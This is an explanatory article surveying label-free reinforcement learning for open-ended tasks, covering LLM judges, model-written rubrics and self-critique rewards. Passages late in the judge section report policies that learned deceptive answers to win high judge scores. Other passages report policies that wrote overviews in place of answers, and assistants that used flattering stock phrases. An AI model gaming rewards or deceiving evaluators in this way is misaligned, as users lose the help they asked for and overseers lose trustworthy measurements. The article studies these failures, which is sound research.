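# Training language models on open-ended tasks without reference answers: model-written rubrics, judges and self-consistency as rewards

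## What it means to train on open-ended tasks without labels

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. Each response gets a number, called the reward, and an update to the model's weights then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer program can check the answer. An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no program that can check them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, which found that 56.4% of real ChatGPT use involves open-ended generation (creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanation). The reward for these tasks has to come from another source, and it is often unclear how much that source still depends on human help.

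*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to manage mild hypertension. One good answer recommends changes to diet, more exercise and a visit to a doctor. Another starts with how to measure blood pressure at home and doesn't mention diet until its fourth paragraph. The two may not share any sentences, so a program that compares each response with a stored answer would mark at least one of them wrong, and probably both.

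String matching is unreliable even with an answer key. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report an audit of four configurations of widely used maths checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference, such as "0.5" for "1/2". On general-science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

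A test suite can't score medical advice either. Programmers test code by running it on inputs with known outputs, but advice can't be executed. The nearest equivalent would be to have a patient follow the advice for six months, which is too slow for a training loop that needs thousands of scores an hour. A program could check for the word "doctor", but "you don't need a doctor" would also pass.

### The two established sources of reward

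Human preferences are the older source of rewards. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people mark the better of two responses, and developers use those choices to train a reward model that gives any new response a single score. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, lists the drawbacks: the reward model needs many annotated comparisons, it gives one coarse score without reasons, and it is prone to reward hacking, where the training reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls.

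Automatic checks are the newer source of rewards. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made popular. The model being trained writes out its reasoning and a final answer, a rule-based program extracts the answer, and the response earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. This removes the need for people to read the responses, but someone still has to supply an answer key or a set of tests for every prompt.

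Developers use rule-based checkers and trained reward models side by side. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code. For tasks without a checkable answer, the developers trained a reward model on curated preference pairs.

### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

Whatever the source of the reward, something has to convert it into a change in the policy. The most common choice among the methods that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tabulate is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict how well a response will score, and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO drops the second network and compares each response with its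 siblings. It works like this:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to one prompt from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; Jayalath and colleagues used 8.
2. Score every response, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward $\mu$ and dividing by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

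4. Assign $A_i$ to every token (word or piece of a word) in response $i$, then update the policy so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a saved earlier copy.

Suppose four responses to the hypertension question score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If every response had scored 0.1 higher, the mean would also have risen by 0.1 and the advantages would be the same, so scoring all the responses too generously by the same amount does no harm. If all four had scored 0.6, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. Gupta and Joshi note that groups with identical scores are common even with a correct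 checker.

Unfortunately, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between scores, which may be pure noise. Scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 also give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so they affect the update as much as widely spread scores would. Motwani and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division.

The formula does not depend on where the $r_i$ came from, so researchers can replace the answer key with another scorer and leave the rest of the method unchanged. But GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

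### What "label-free" leaves in

The usual replacement scorer is a judge, a language model that scores responses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates reference-based judges, which are given a ground-truth answer along with the response, from reference-free judges, which are given only the prompt and the response. Either kind can use a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. For the hypertension question, the criteria might include "suggests changes to diet or exercise" and "avoids a definitive diagnosis", and the judge answers yes or no to each.

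Training is label-free if it uses no reference answers, human preferences or human-written criteria for the training prompts. A stronger model may still write the rubric or do the judging, even though its own training drew on a great deal of human judgement. Methods differ widely in how much of this supervision they keep. Rubrics as Rewards, a method by Gunjal and colleagues, derives a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer. At the other extreme, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studies a closed loop in which the algorithm gets a set of prompts and one model, which has to produce every solution, verdict and piece of feedback.

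| Supervision that remains | Named example | What comes from outside the policy | Label-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human criteria | Rubric Curriculum RL (Motwani and colleagues) | A hand-specified list of criteria; a frozen copy of the policy does the judging | No |
| Reference answers | Rubrics as Rewards | An answer to each training prompt, as the basis for its rubric | No |
| Preference pairs | The reward model for open-ended tasks in *Step 3.5 Flash* | Pairs of responses with the better one marked | No |
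| A stronger model as rubric generator or judge | Compute as Teacher (Jayalath and colleagues) | Verdicts from GPT-4o on each criterion | Yes |
| Only the policy itself | Closed-loop self-evolution (Qi and colleagues) | The prompts | Yes |

The top row is a borderline case because people specify the criteria, although nobody labels the responses. Motwani and colleagues say that their method needs no human annotations and no stronger teacher. For their experiments on health advice, they built 13 general criteria from the rubrics of HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, so those criteria reflect the judgement of the physicians who designed the rubrics.

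Compute as Teacher has neither reference answers nor human-written criteria, so it relies on a judge, GPT-4o, to score the responses of policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Jayalath and colleagues also compared two other judges, with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy. The trained policy scored 0.48 on HealthBench with a judge of its own size and 0.54 with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Both scores came from Llama 3 70B, a close relative of the larger judge, so part of the gain may come from a better fit to that model family and not from better feedback during training. Motwani and colleagues observe that Rubrics as Rewards also often uses a judge larger and stronger than the policy.

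In the bottom row, "only the policy itself" means that the training in question adds no *new* supervision. Human input still enters earlier, because Qi and colleagues start from models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, and such tuning commonly draws on human demonstrations and preferences.

### Rewards that still need a known answer

"Verifier-free" is easy to mistake for "label-free". Several methods from 2025 throw away the checker and keep the answer key. In VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, the policy writes only its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$. The training program then appends the known reference answer $y^\star$, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to it:

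$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z)$$

Reasoning that leads towards the right answer makes that answer more probable. If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the ordinary 0-or-1 reward on average, with less noise, since it removes the luck of which final answer the policy happens to sample. *RLPR* (2025) takes the average probability of the reference answer's tokens, where VeriFree in effect multiplies them. JEPO, the method of *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), aims at long answers such as whole proofs and gives a group of reasoning traces a joint reward:

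$$R_{\text{JEPO}} = \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z_i)$$

All of these contain $y^\star$. Without a reference answer there is nothing to compute.

Rewards based on the probability of a reference answer also have trouble with long answers. If the policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on long answers and found that VeriFree's stayed flat for this reason. Rewards based on the logarithm of the probability kept working, but they only matched plain fine-tuning on the reference answers, and the policy's reasoning shrank to almost nothing during training. On the hypertension question, VeriFree would score how well the policy's reasoning predicts one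 particular person's wording, and would never score the policy's own advice.

### Why a model could supervise itself

An obvious objection to the bottom row of the table is that a policy able to recognise better advice should have written it in the first place. The standard reply is that judging is easier than writing, because a judge only has to rank a few answers rather than search a huge space of possible ones.

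Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this precise. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of the answers from a model $f$. A verifier $g$ scores those answers with $\hat{u}_g$, and a function $w$ turns scores into weights, for example by keeping everything above a threshold and discarding the rest. The generation-verification gap is the improvement in average quality from this reweighting:

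$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Self-improvement is the case $g = f$, and it can work even when the model is a fairly poor judge. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and that as a judge it keeps 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Two thirds of the surviving answers are then good, a gap of about 17 percentage points, and training on them can move the policy towards that level. If the model kept 60% of both kinds, the gap would be zero.

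The argument assumes that the policy's answers vary in quality, that the judge's scores track true quality among those answers, and that the update reproduces the filtered mixture faithfully. The second assumption matters most. On maths problems, Song and colleagues found no positive gap for the smallest models with nearly any way of asking for a verdict. With some ways of asking, the gap grew with pre-training compute when measured relative to the room left for improvement. When they repeated the procedure, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less diverse. Most models also failed to improve themselves on information retrieval, which makes sense because a model that lacks a fact can't use it to check an answer. This is a concern for anyone who wants to train on health advice, much of which is recall.

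Those experiments had answer keys, but Motwani and colleagues tested the idea on short fiction, which has none. A model wrote $N$ stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and picked a winner. GPT-5.2 then compared the winners with single attempts. It preferred the winners more than half the time from $N = 2$ onwards, and their advantage grew with $N$ and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. Because GPT-5.2 judged the quality, some of this effect could come from biases it shares with the model that picked the winners. Three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, though that result is partly due to the hand-specified criteria.

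*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that self-verification does not naturally improve with scale, and that training a model to generate better answers does not make it correspondingly better at checking them. This seems to conflict with the growing gaps that Song and colleagues and Motwani and colleagues measured. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things, since a gap measures how much selection helps and not how accurate the verdicts are. Song and colleagues also found that a larger gap need not go with more accurate generation.

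Qi and colleagues tested how much a model can improve by training on its own verdicts. They used logic puzzles with known solutions so that they could compare the results with training on true labels. Gemma 3 4B started at 31.0% accuracy. Training on its own verdicts raised this to between 40.7% and 44.8%, depending on how elaborate the procedure was, while training on true labels raised it to 53.3%. The 12-billion-parameter model did almost as well with its own verdicts as with true labels (52.8% against 53.6%) when it could revise its answers over several turns, but the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed. The same comparison is impossible for hypertension advice, which has no true labels.

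A second argument for self-supervision is that a group of responses can hold more information than any one of them, since one may contain the right intermediate step and another the right conclusion. Jayalath and colleagues had Qwen 3 4B write a new answer to competition maths problems after reading its earlier attempts. Accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.80 when it read one attempt and to 0.85 when it read eight, compared with 0.81 for a majority vote. This argument depends on the attempts going wrong in different places. If all eight responses contain the same false claim about blood pressure, pooling them only makes the claim look better supported. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite theoretical work by Huang and colleagues on a similar limit of self-rewarding in general, which can sharpen what the model already covers but cannot create new information.

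Three kinds of reward replace labels: judgement, rubrics and agreement. In judgement, a model gives a response an overall score or picks the better of two. In rubric-based training, a model writes criteria for the prompt and a judge checks the response against them. In agreement, a response earns reward when it matches what most of the policy's other samples say, which is simple to check for a number but much harder for a page of advice.

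## Rewards from a model's overall judgement

The simplest substitute for an answer key is to show a judge model the prompt and the response and ask how good the response is. Nobody has to write a reference answer or a rubric, and the same instructions work for a short story and for hypertension advice.

### Scoring one response at a time

In direct scoring, the judge returns a number on a fixed scale, often 1 to 10. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a scale of 0 to 9 in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a study from Meta and Yale. They instructed the judge to check first whether the response does what the user asked, then to consider helpfulness, accuracy, detail and harmlessness, and to reply with a single integer.

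Whole numbers make a coarse reward. A judge that can only return integers will often give all eight responses in a GRPO group a 7, and such a tie teaches the policy nothing. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it outputs one, and Liu and colleagues used those probabilities to compute an expected score:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the score $x$, rescaled so that the ten probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies the information lost by keeping only a single score as a main reason why a judge's scores contradict its own comparisons. In *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), scores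 computed from the whole distribution usually beat single scores, and the best scoring scale varied between judges and datasets.

Expected scores break ties, but some of the differences they reveal are noise, which GRPO then amplifies. Expected scores also add less detail when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that reasoning often concentrates the probability on one score, which brings the mean close to the most likely score, and that judges often did better without reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the training results of Liu and colleagues, described below, where judges that reasoned seemed at first to be far more useful.

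### Comparing responses in pairs

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one, so it never has to decide what a 7 means. To get a reward for each response, Liu and colleagues compared it with the others in its group and took the share of comparisons that it won:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the judge prefers } y_i \text{ to } y_j\big]$$

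In a group of eight, a response that beats five of the other seven gets $5/7$, or about 0.71.

The drawback of comparing responses in pairs is the number of judge calls. Eight responses need eight calls to a judge that scores them directly, but 28 to one that compares every pair, or 56 if it sees each pair in both orders. A group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, forms 2,016 pairs. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, which kept them from running larger experiments.

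The average win rate within a group also can't show progress. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average is always one half, however good the responses are. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o. Another problem is that a judge that has to name a winner will rank eight responses even if they are equally good, so the resulting advantages reflect arbitrary choices.

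### Length, position and familiar style

Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. Position bias is the easiest to measure, because swapping the two responses should never change the winner. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, GPT-OSS-120b had the lowest rate of picking the same slot both times, and therefore different summaries, at 24%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 53%, where random choice would give 50%. Some of the pairs were probably close to ties, where inconsistent verdicts matter less, but a training run would treat those verdicts as real preferences. Averaging over both orders removes a consistent bias towards one slot but doubles the number of calls.

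A judge has length bias if it scores longer responses higher even when the extra text adds nothing. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, compares twelve judges with human annotators. In each category it reports, between five and twelve of the judges favoured the longer response more often than people did. The human comparison matters because longer answers are sometimes better and people like them too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) found that cues of verbosity and confidence shifted judges' verdicts even between identical summaries.

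Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, or those of related models. It is hard to establish because a strong model's responses may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that used tasks with checkable answers to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. *PRIMEAPE* measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the corresponding figure for six unrelated control judges. The remainder was positive for most pairs of related models and most criteria.

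These biases affect training differently. Every response in a GRPO group comes from the same policy, so a judge that favors the policy's general style raises all the scores equally and leaves their advantages unchanged. Length does vary within a group, so a length bias makes the policy's responses longer with each update. If the judge gives higher scores to familiar wording, the policy's most typical responses should also outscore its unusual ones, which would be bad for fiction. Self-preference probably does more harm at evaluation, when a judge from the same family as the trained policy compares it with other models.

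*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that using several judges and swapping the order of the responses reduce the variation between verdicts but leave the biases that all the judges share. Judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This suggests that judges rely heavily on what is easy to count, although they were rating verbosity and not quality.

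### Written principles and self-judgement

Training on a model's verdicts goes back at least to 2022, when *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) used them to make an assistant less harmful. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 general principles. For each comparison, they gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses and one principle drawn at random, such as an instruction to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They used the probabilities the model assigned to the two responses as the label. They then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning without further judgements from the language model.

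Constitutional AI removed the human labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the principles and the helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, though, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive refusal, while the older human labels probably rewarded evasion.

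Bai and colleagues had already found that confident judges cause problems. Labels based on the model's probabilities worked much better than 0s and 1s, but when the model reasoned before judging, its probabilities went almost to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. Too much training also produced assistants that were overly harsh, or that scored well by telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts.

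*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) had the policy judge its own responses, then trained it on the resulting preferences. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also had the model judge its own judgements, so that it trained as a judge as well as a writer. A fixed judge may eventually be unable to tell an improving policy's better responses from its worse ones. But a model that trains itself as a judge can reinforce its own mistakes, because nothing from outside corrects them.

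### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 does get corrections from outside. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model writes several responses to an open-ended prompt, and K2, acting as critic, ranks them by comparing them in pairs. Three sets of written criteria guide the comparisons:

- Core criteria apply to responses in general. They cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery.
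- Prescriptive criteria are there to prevent reward hacking. A response must not open by praising the user or the question, and must not explain why it is a good response.
- Moonshot's data team wrote further criteria for particular kinds of instruction.

The critic may weigh most of these criteria against its own assessment of quality, so the result is closer to an overall judgement than to a checklist.

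Human supervision enters this loop in several places. Moonshot first trained K2 to judge on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic with responses to prompts that have checkable answers, so that the critic's standards would keep up with the policy. The idea is that learning to spot wrong solutions in mathematics also makes the critic better at judging essays. This is plausible when an essay's quality depends on its argument, but much less so when it depends on style.

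K2 won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. In July 2025, it ranked fifth overall in LMSYS Arena, where people vote. Both results reflect all of K2's training, so they don't show how much the self-critique reward contributed.

Moonshot admits that K2 may sound more certain than it should, because the criteria penalise disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer. A judge's own biases could make this worse. Tapwal and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which language models marked down expressions of uncertainty but people did not. A patient seeking advice on hypertension needs hedges such as "this may not apply if you have kidney disease". Moonshot limited length separately by setting a token budget for each type of task and penalising responses that exceeded it.

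### Training a judge on its own verdicts

A developer without preference data could still try to improve the judge by training it on verdicts that it gives consistently. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, did this with a judge that writes a short critique of two responses and then names the better one. For each pair, the judge gives $K = 8$ verdicts $y_j$, with $-1$ for the first response and $+1$ for the second. Its pseudo-label in round $n$ combines the average of these verdicts with the average of the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds:

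$$\hat{y}^{(n)} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat{y}^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose a vote for the first response counts as −1 and a vote for the second as +1. If five of the eight verdicts favour the first response, they average −0.25. If three of the four earlier pseudo-labels favoured the second, they average +0.5. The sum is positive, so the new pseudo-label favours the second response, even though most of the current verdicts favour the first. Each verdict then gets a reward of +1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't. If the sum is zero, the pair gives no reward. A matching verdict gets a bonus of 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the judge's other critiques of the same pair.

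This training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks for judges from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 72.5 for reinforcement learning with human labels and 71.7 for plain majority voting. The memory of earlier rounds matters most, because without it the average was 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's. The training also reduced position bias. When a verdict counted only if it was right with the two answers in either order, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, compared with 71.4% after training on human labels.

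Liang and colleagues present the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training data. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. Without labels, a filter based on unanimity would also have removed the pairs on which all eight verdicts were wrong. The filter concentrates training on pairs that are difficult for the judge, and it is unclear how much of the gain depends on this filtering.

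All of these benchmarks test a judge on a fixed set of responses, but during training the responses shift toward whatever the judge rewards.

### What policies learn from judges

Liu and colleagues tested what happens then. Because real quality is hard to measure, they used the scores of one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. It scored about 164,000 responses, and they trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate those scores. Some judges learned to give a score directly. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the gold standard's written reasoning before giving a score, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to gpt-oss-120b's. The researchers then used the judges' scores as rewards to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' responses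 to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold standard rose and then fell, which is the usual pattern of reward over-optimization. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall. A penalty for drifting away from the original policy did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried.

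When policies were trained with 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, their scores from the gold standard kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly fast. Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies had learned to win high scores from the gold standard with deceptive answers that did not do what the user had asked. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge used the same strategy. The gold standard was already instructed to mark down responses crafted to win a high score, and several rewrites of its instructions aimed at this trick did not help.

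The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 judged the policies on Arena-Hard, which uses different prompts and pairwise comparison. The Llama policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini-2.0-flash, ranking above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. On the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, had also learned to deceive. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that a judge from another company would not have. Even so, a high win rate with a single model as judge is weak evidence that a policy writes well.

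Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges had to be trained to copy the gold standard's reasoning. Those trained only to match its scores led to the same rise and fall as judges that did not reason. A likely explanation is that a judge that learns the gold standard's reasoning also learns its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the judge also gets higher scores from the gold standard. When a judge has weaknesses of its own, exploiting them does not raise the gold standard's scores, and the hacking becomes visible. If so, the judges that copied the reasoning did not prevent reward hacking, and the experiment could not detect it because it relied on the gold standard's scores.

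Agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of responses, the usual way to choose a judge, predicted little of this. Liu and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
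| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-8B, copied short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
| Qwen3-8B, copied medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning |
| Qwen3-4B, copied long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising, through deception |
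| Qwen3-8B, copied long reasoning (about 982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising, through deception |

The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the policies trained with the larger judge scored much lower. The test responses came from a pool of ordinary models, so the test could not show how a judge would score the strange responses that a policy produces after a thousand updates.

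Rubrics did little to stop policies from hacking the reward when the judge did not reason. The gold-standard judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge was given it both during its own training and while scoring the policy. Rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original Qwen3-14B, which was not trained as a judge, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 for the trained judge. The judge gave one overall score after reading the whole rubric, so the experiment doesn't settle whether separate verdicts on each criterion would be harder to hack.

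## Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer

A rubric replaces one broad question about a response with a list of narrow ones, so the quality of the reward depends heavily on who writes the list. In label-free training, a language model called a rubric generator reads the prompt and writes the criteria. In the simplest version, the generator receives only the prompt, so the criteria can only come from the prompt and from what the model learned in training.

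### From a prompt to a list of criteria

A rubric generator has five jobs, which it usually does in a single call:

1. Work out what the user needs, including requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, give the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks whether or not the user mentions them.
2. Sketch what a strong answer would contain.
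3. List the ways in which a response is likely to fail.
4. Turn both lists into criteria that a judge can check one at a time.
5. Give each criterion a weight.

The instructions for writing a rubric can be short. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) told Qwen3-14B to act as a physician who writes criteria for grading a health assistant. The model had to assign positive points to things a good response should do and negative points to things it must avoid.

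Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, add rules for individual criteria. Each criterion should have a clear condition for passing, test a single requirement, and make sense without the prompt or the other criteria. The last rule matters because their judge receives only the response and one criterion, so it can't check a criterion like "answers the user's question".

With their weights of 5, 3 and 1 for critical, major and minor criteria, a rubric for "How can I manage mild hypertension?" might look like this:

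| No. | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends eating less salt or another specific change of diet | 5 |
| 2 | Recommends regular exercise | 5 |
| 3 | Advises the user to see a doctor or nurse | 5 |
| 4 | Tells the user to get emergency help for a very high reading with symptoms such as chest pain | 5 |
| 5 | Does not tell the user to start, stop or change a prescription drug without medical advice | 5 |
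| 6 | Explains how to measure blood pressure at home | 3 |
| 7 | Mentions limiting alcohol | 3 |
| 8 | Gives accurate and complete advice | 5 |
| 9 | Explains any medical terms it uses | 1 |

Criterion 8 is weak. It tests two things, so a response that is accurate but incomplete has no correct verdict. It also leaves the judge to decide what complete advice would be, which is the overall judgement the rubric was supposed to replace. Almost any fluent response will pass, so the criterion will usually add 5 points to every response in a GRPO group and leave the advantages unchanged. A better rubric would replace it with specific criteria, such as "says that some people need medication even if they change their diet and exercise" and "does not claim that a food or supplement cures hypertension".

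A model can also get the weights wrong. One of Dhole's test prompts came from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. Qwen3-14B wrote a rubric of ten criteria from the prompt alone, and gave negative points to five that describe good behaviour, such as "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" (−5 points). The judge adds up the points of every criterion that a response satisfies, so a response that satisfied all ten would score 17 − 17 = 0, while one that satisfied only the positive criteria and gave dangerous advice would score 17. One can fix this by reversing the signs, or by using only positive weights as Tkachenko and colleagues do. Such mistakes were probably common. In Dhole's tests, physicians' responses to 300 health prompts averaged −0.035 with rubrics written from the prompt alone, against 0.366 with the physicians'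 own rubrics.

Rubrics that a model writes without a reference answer can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons. GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time, worse than guessing, with rubrics it had written from the prompt alone. On a large set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 55.2%. Because it had not seen the responses when it wrote the rubrics, it had no way of knowing which criteria would separate them.

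### Using sample responses to find better criteria

One remedy is to show the generator some responses first. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does this in its method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). Four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters write responses that vary a lot in quality. Given these responses, Qwen2.5-72B lists the ways a response to the prompt could fail, writes each as a yes-or-no question, and rates its importance from 0 to 100.

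The researchers compared these checklists with ones that the same model wrote from the prompt alone. They reviewed 50 prompts by hand and judged that 90% of the items in the new checklists tested a single thing, compared with 68% in the prompt-only ones. They preferred the new checklists overall, 56% to 38%, and rated them as more comprehensive, but GPT-4o reviewed 500 prompts and rated them as slightly less comprehensive.

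The training results more clearly favour checklists based on sample responses. The researchers scored pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained the model to prefer the winners with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs instead of sampling new responses as GRPO does. Before training, the model met every constraint 71.4% of the time on FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints. This rose to 72.8% with checklists written from the prompt alone and to 75.3% with checklists based on sample responses. Training on scores from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist gave 70.3%, so the checklists helped.

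The title overstates the results. Training with Skywork, a scalar reward model, gave a win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 36.2% for RLCF. RLCF was the only method that improved every benchmark, but three of the five test explicit constraints, which checklists are good at catching. Its success on those three is weaker evidence that it would help with essays or advice.

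Early RLCF experiments also produced reward hacking, with some policies writing an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added the same criterion to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It requires the response to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and to suit the context. A person wrote this criterion, so RLCF's criteria are not entirely model-written, although a model wrote the other items for its 130,000 prompts.

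### Splitting coarse criteria

Shen and colleagues use sample responses differently. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), looks for criteria that too many good responses satisfy:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four responses to the prompt.
2. The generator reads the prompt and the eight responses and proposes a first rubric, with 7.4 criteria on average.
3. If more than two of the responses satisfy a criterion, the generator splits it into narrower ones. "Recommends a healthier diet" might become "gives a daily limit for salt" and "names foods that are high in salt".
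4. One filter removes any criterion that favours responses from Llama 3 8B over responses from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
5. The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals. By then the rubric has about 20 criteria.

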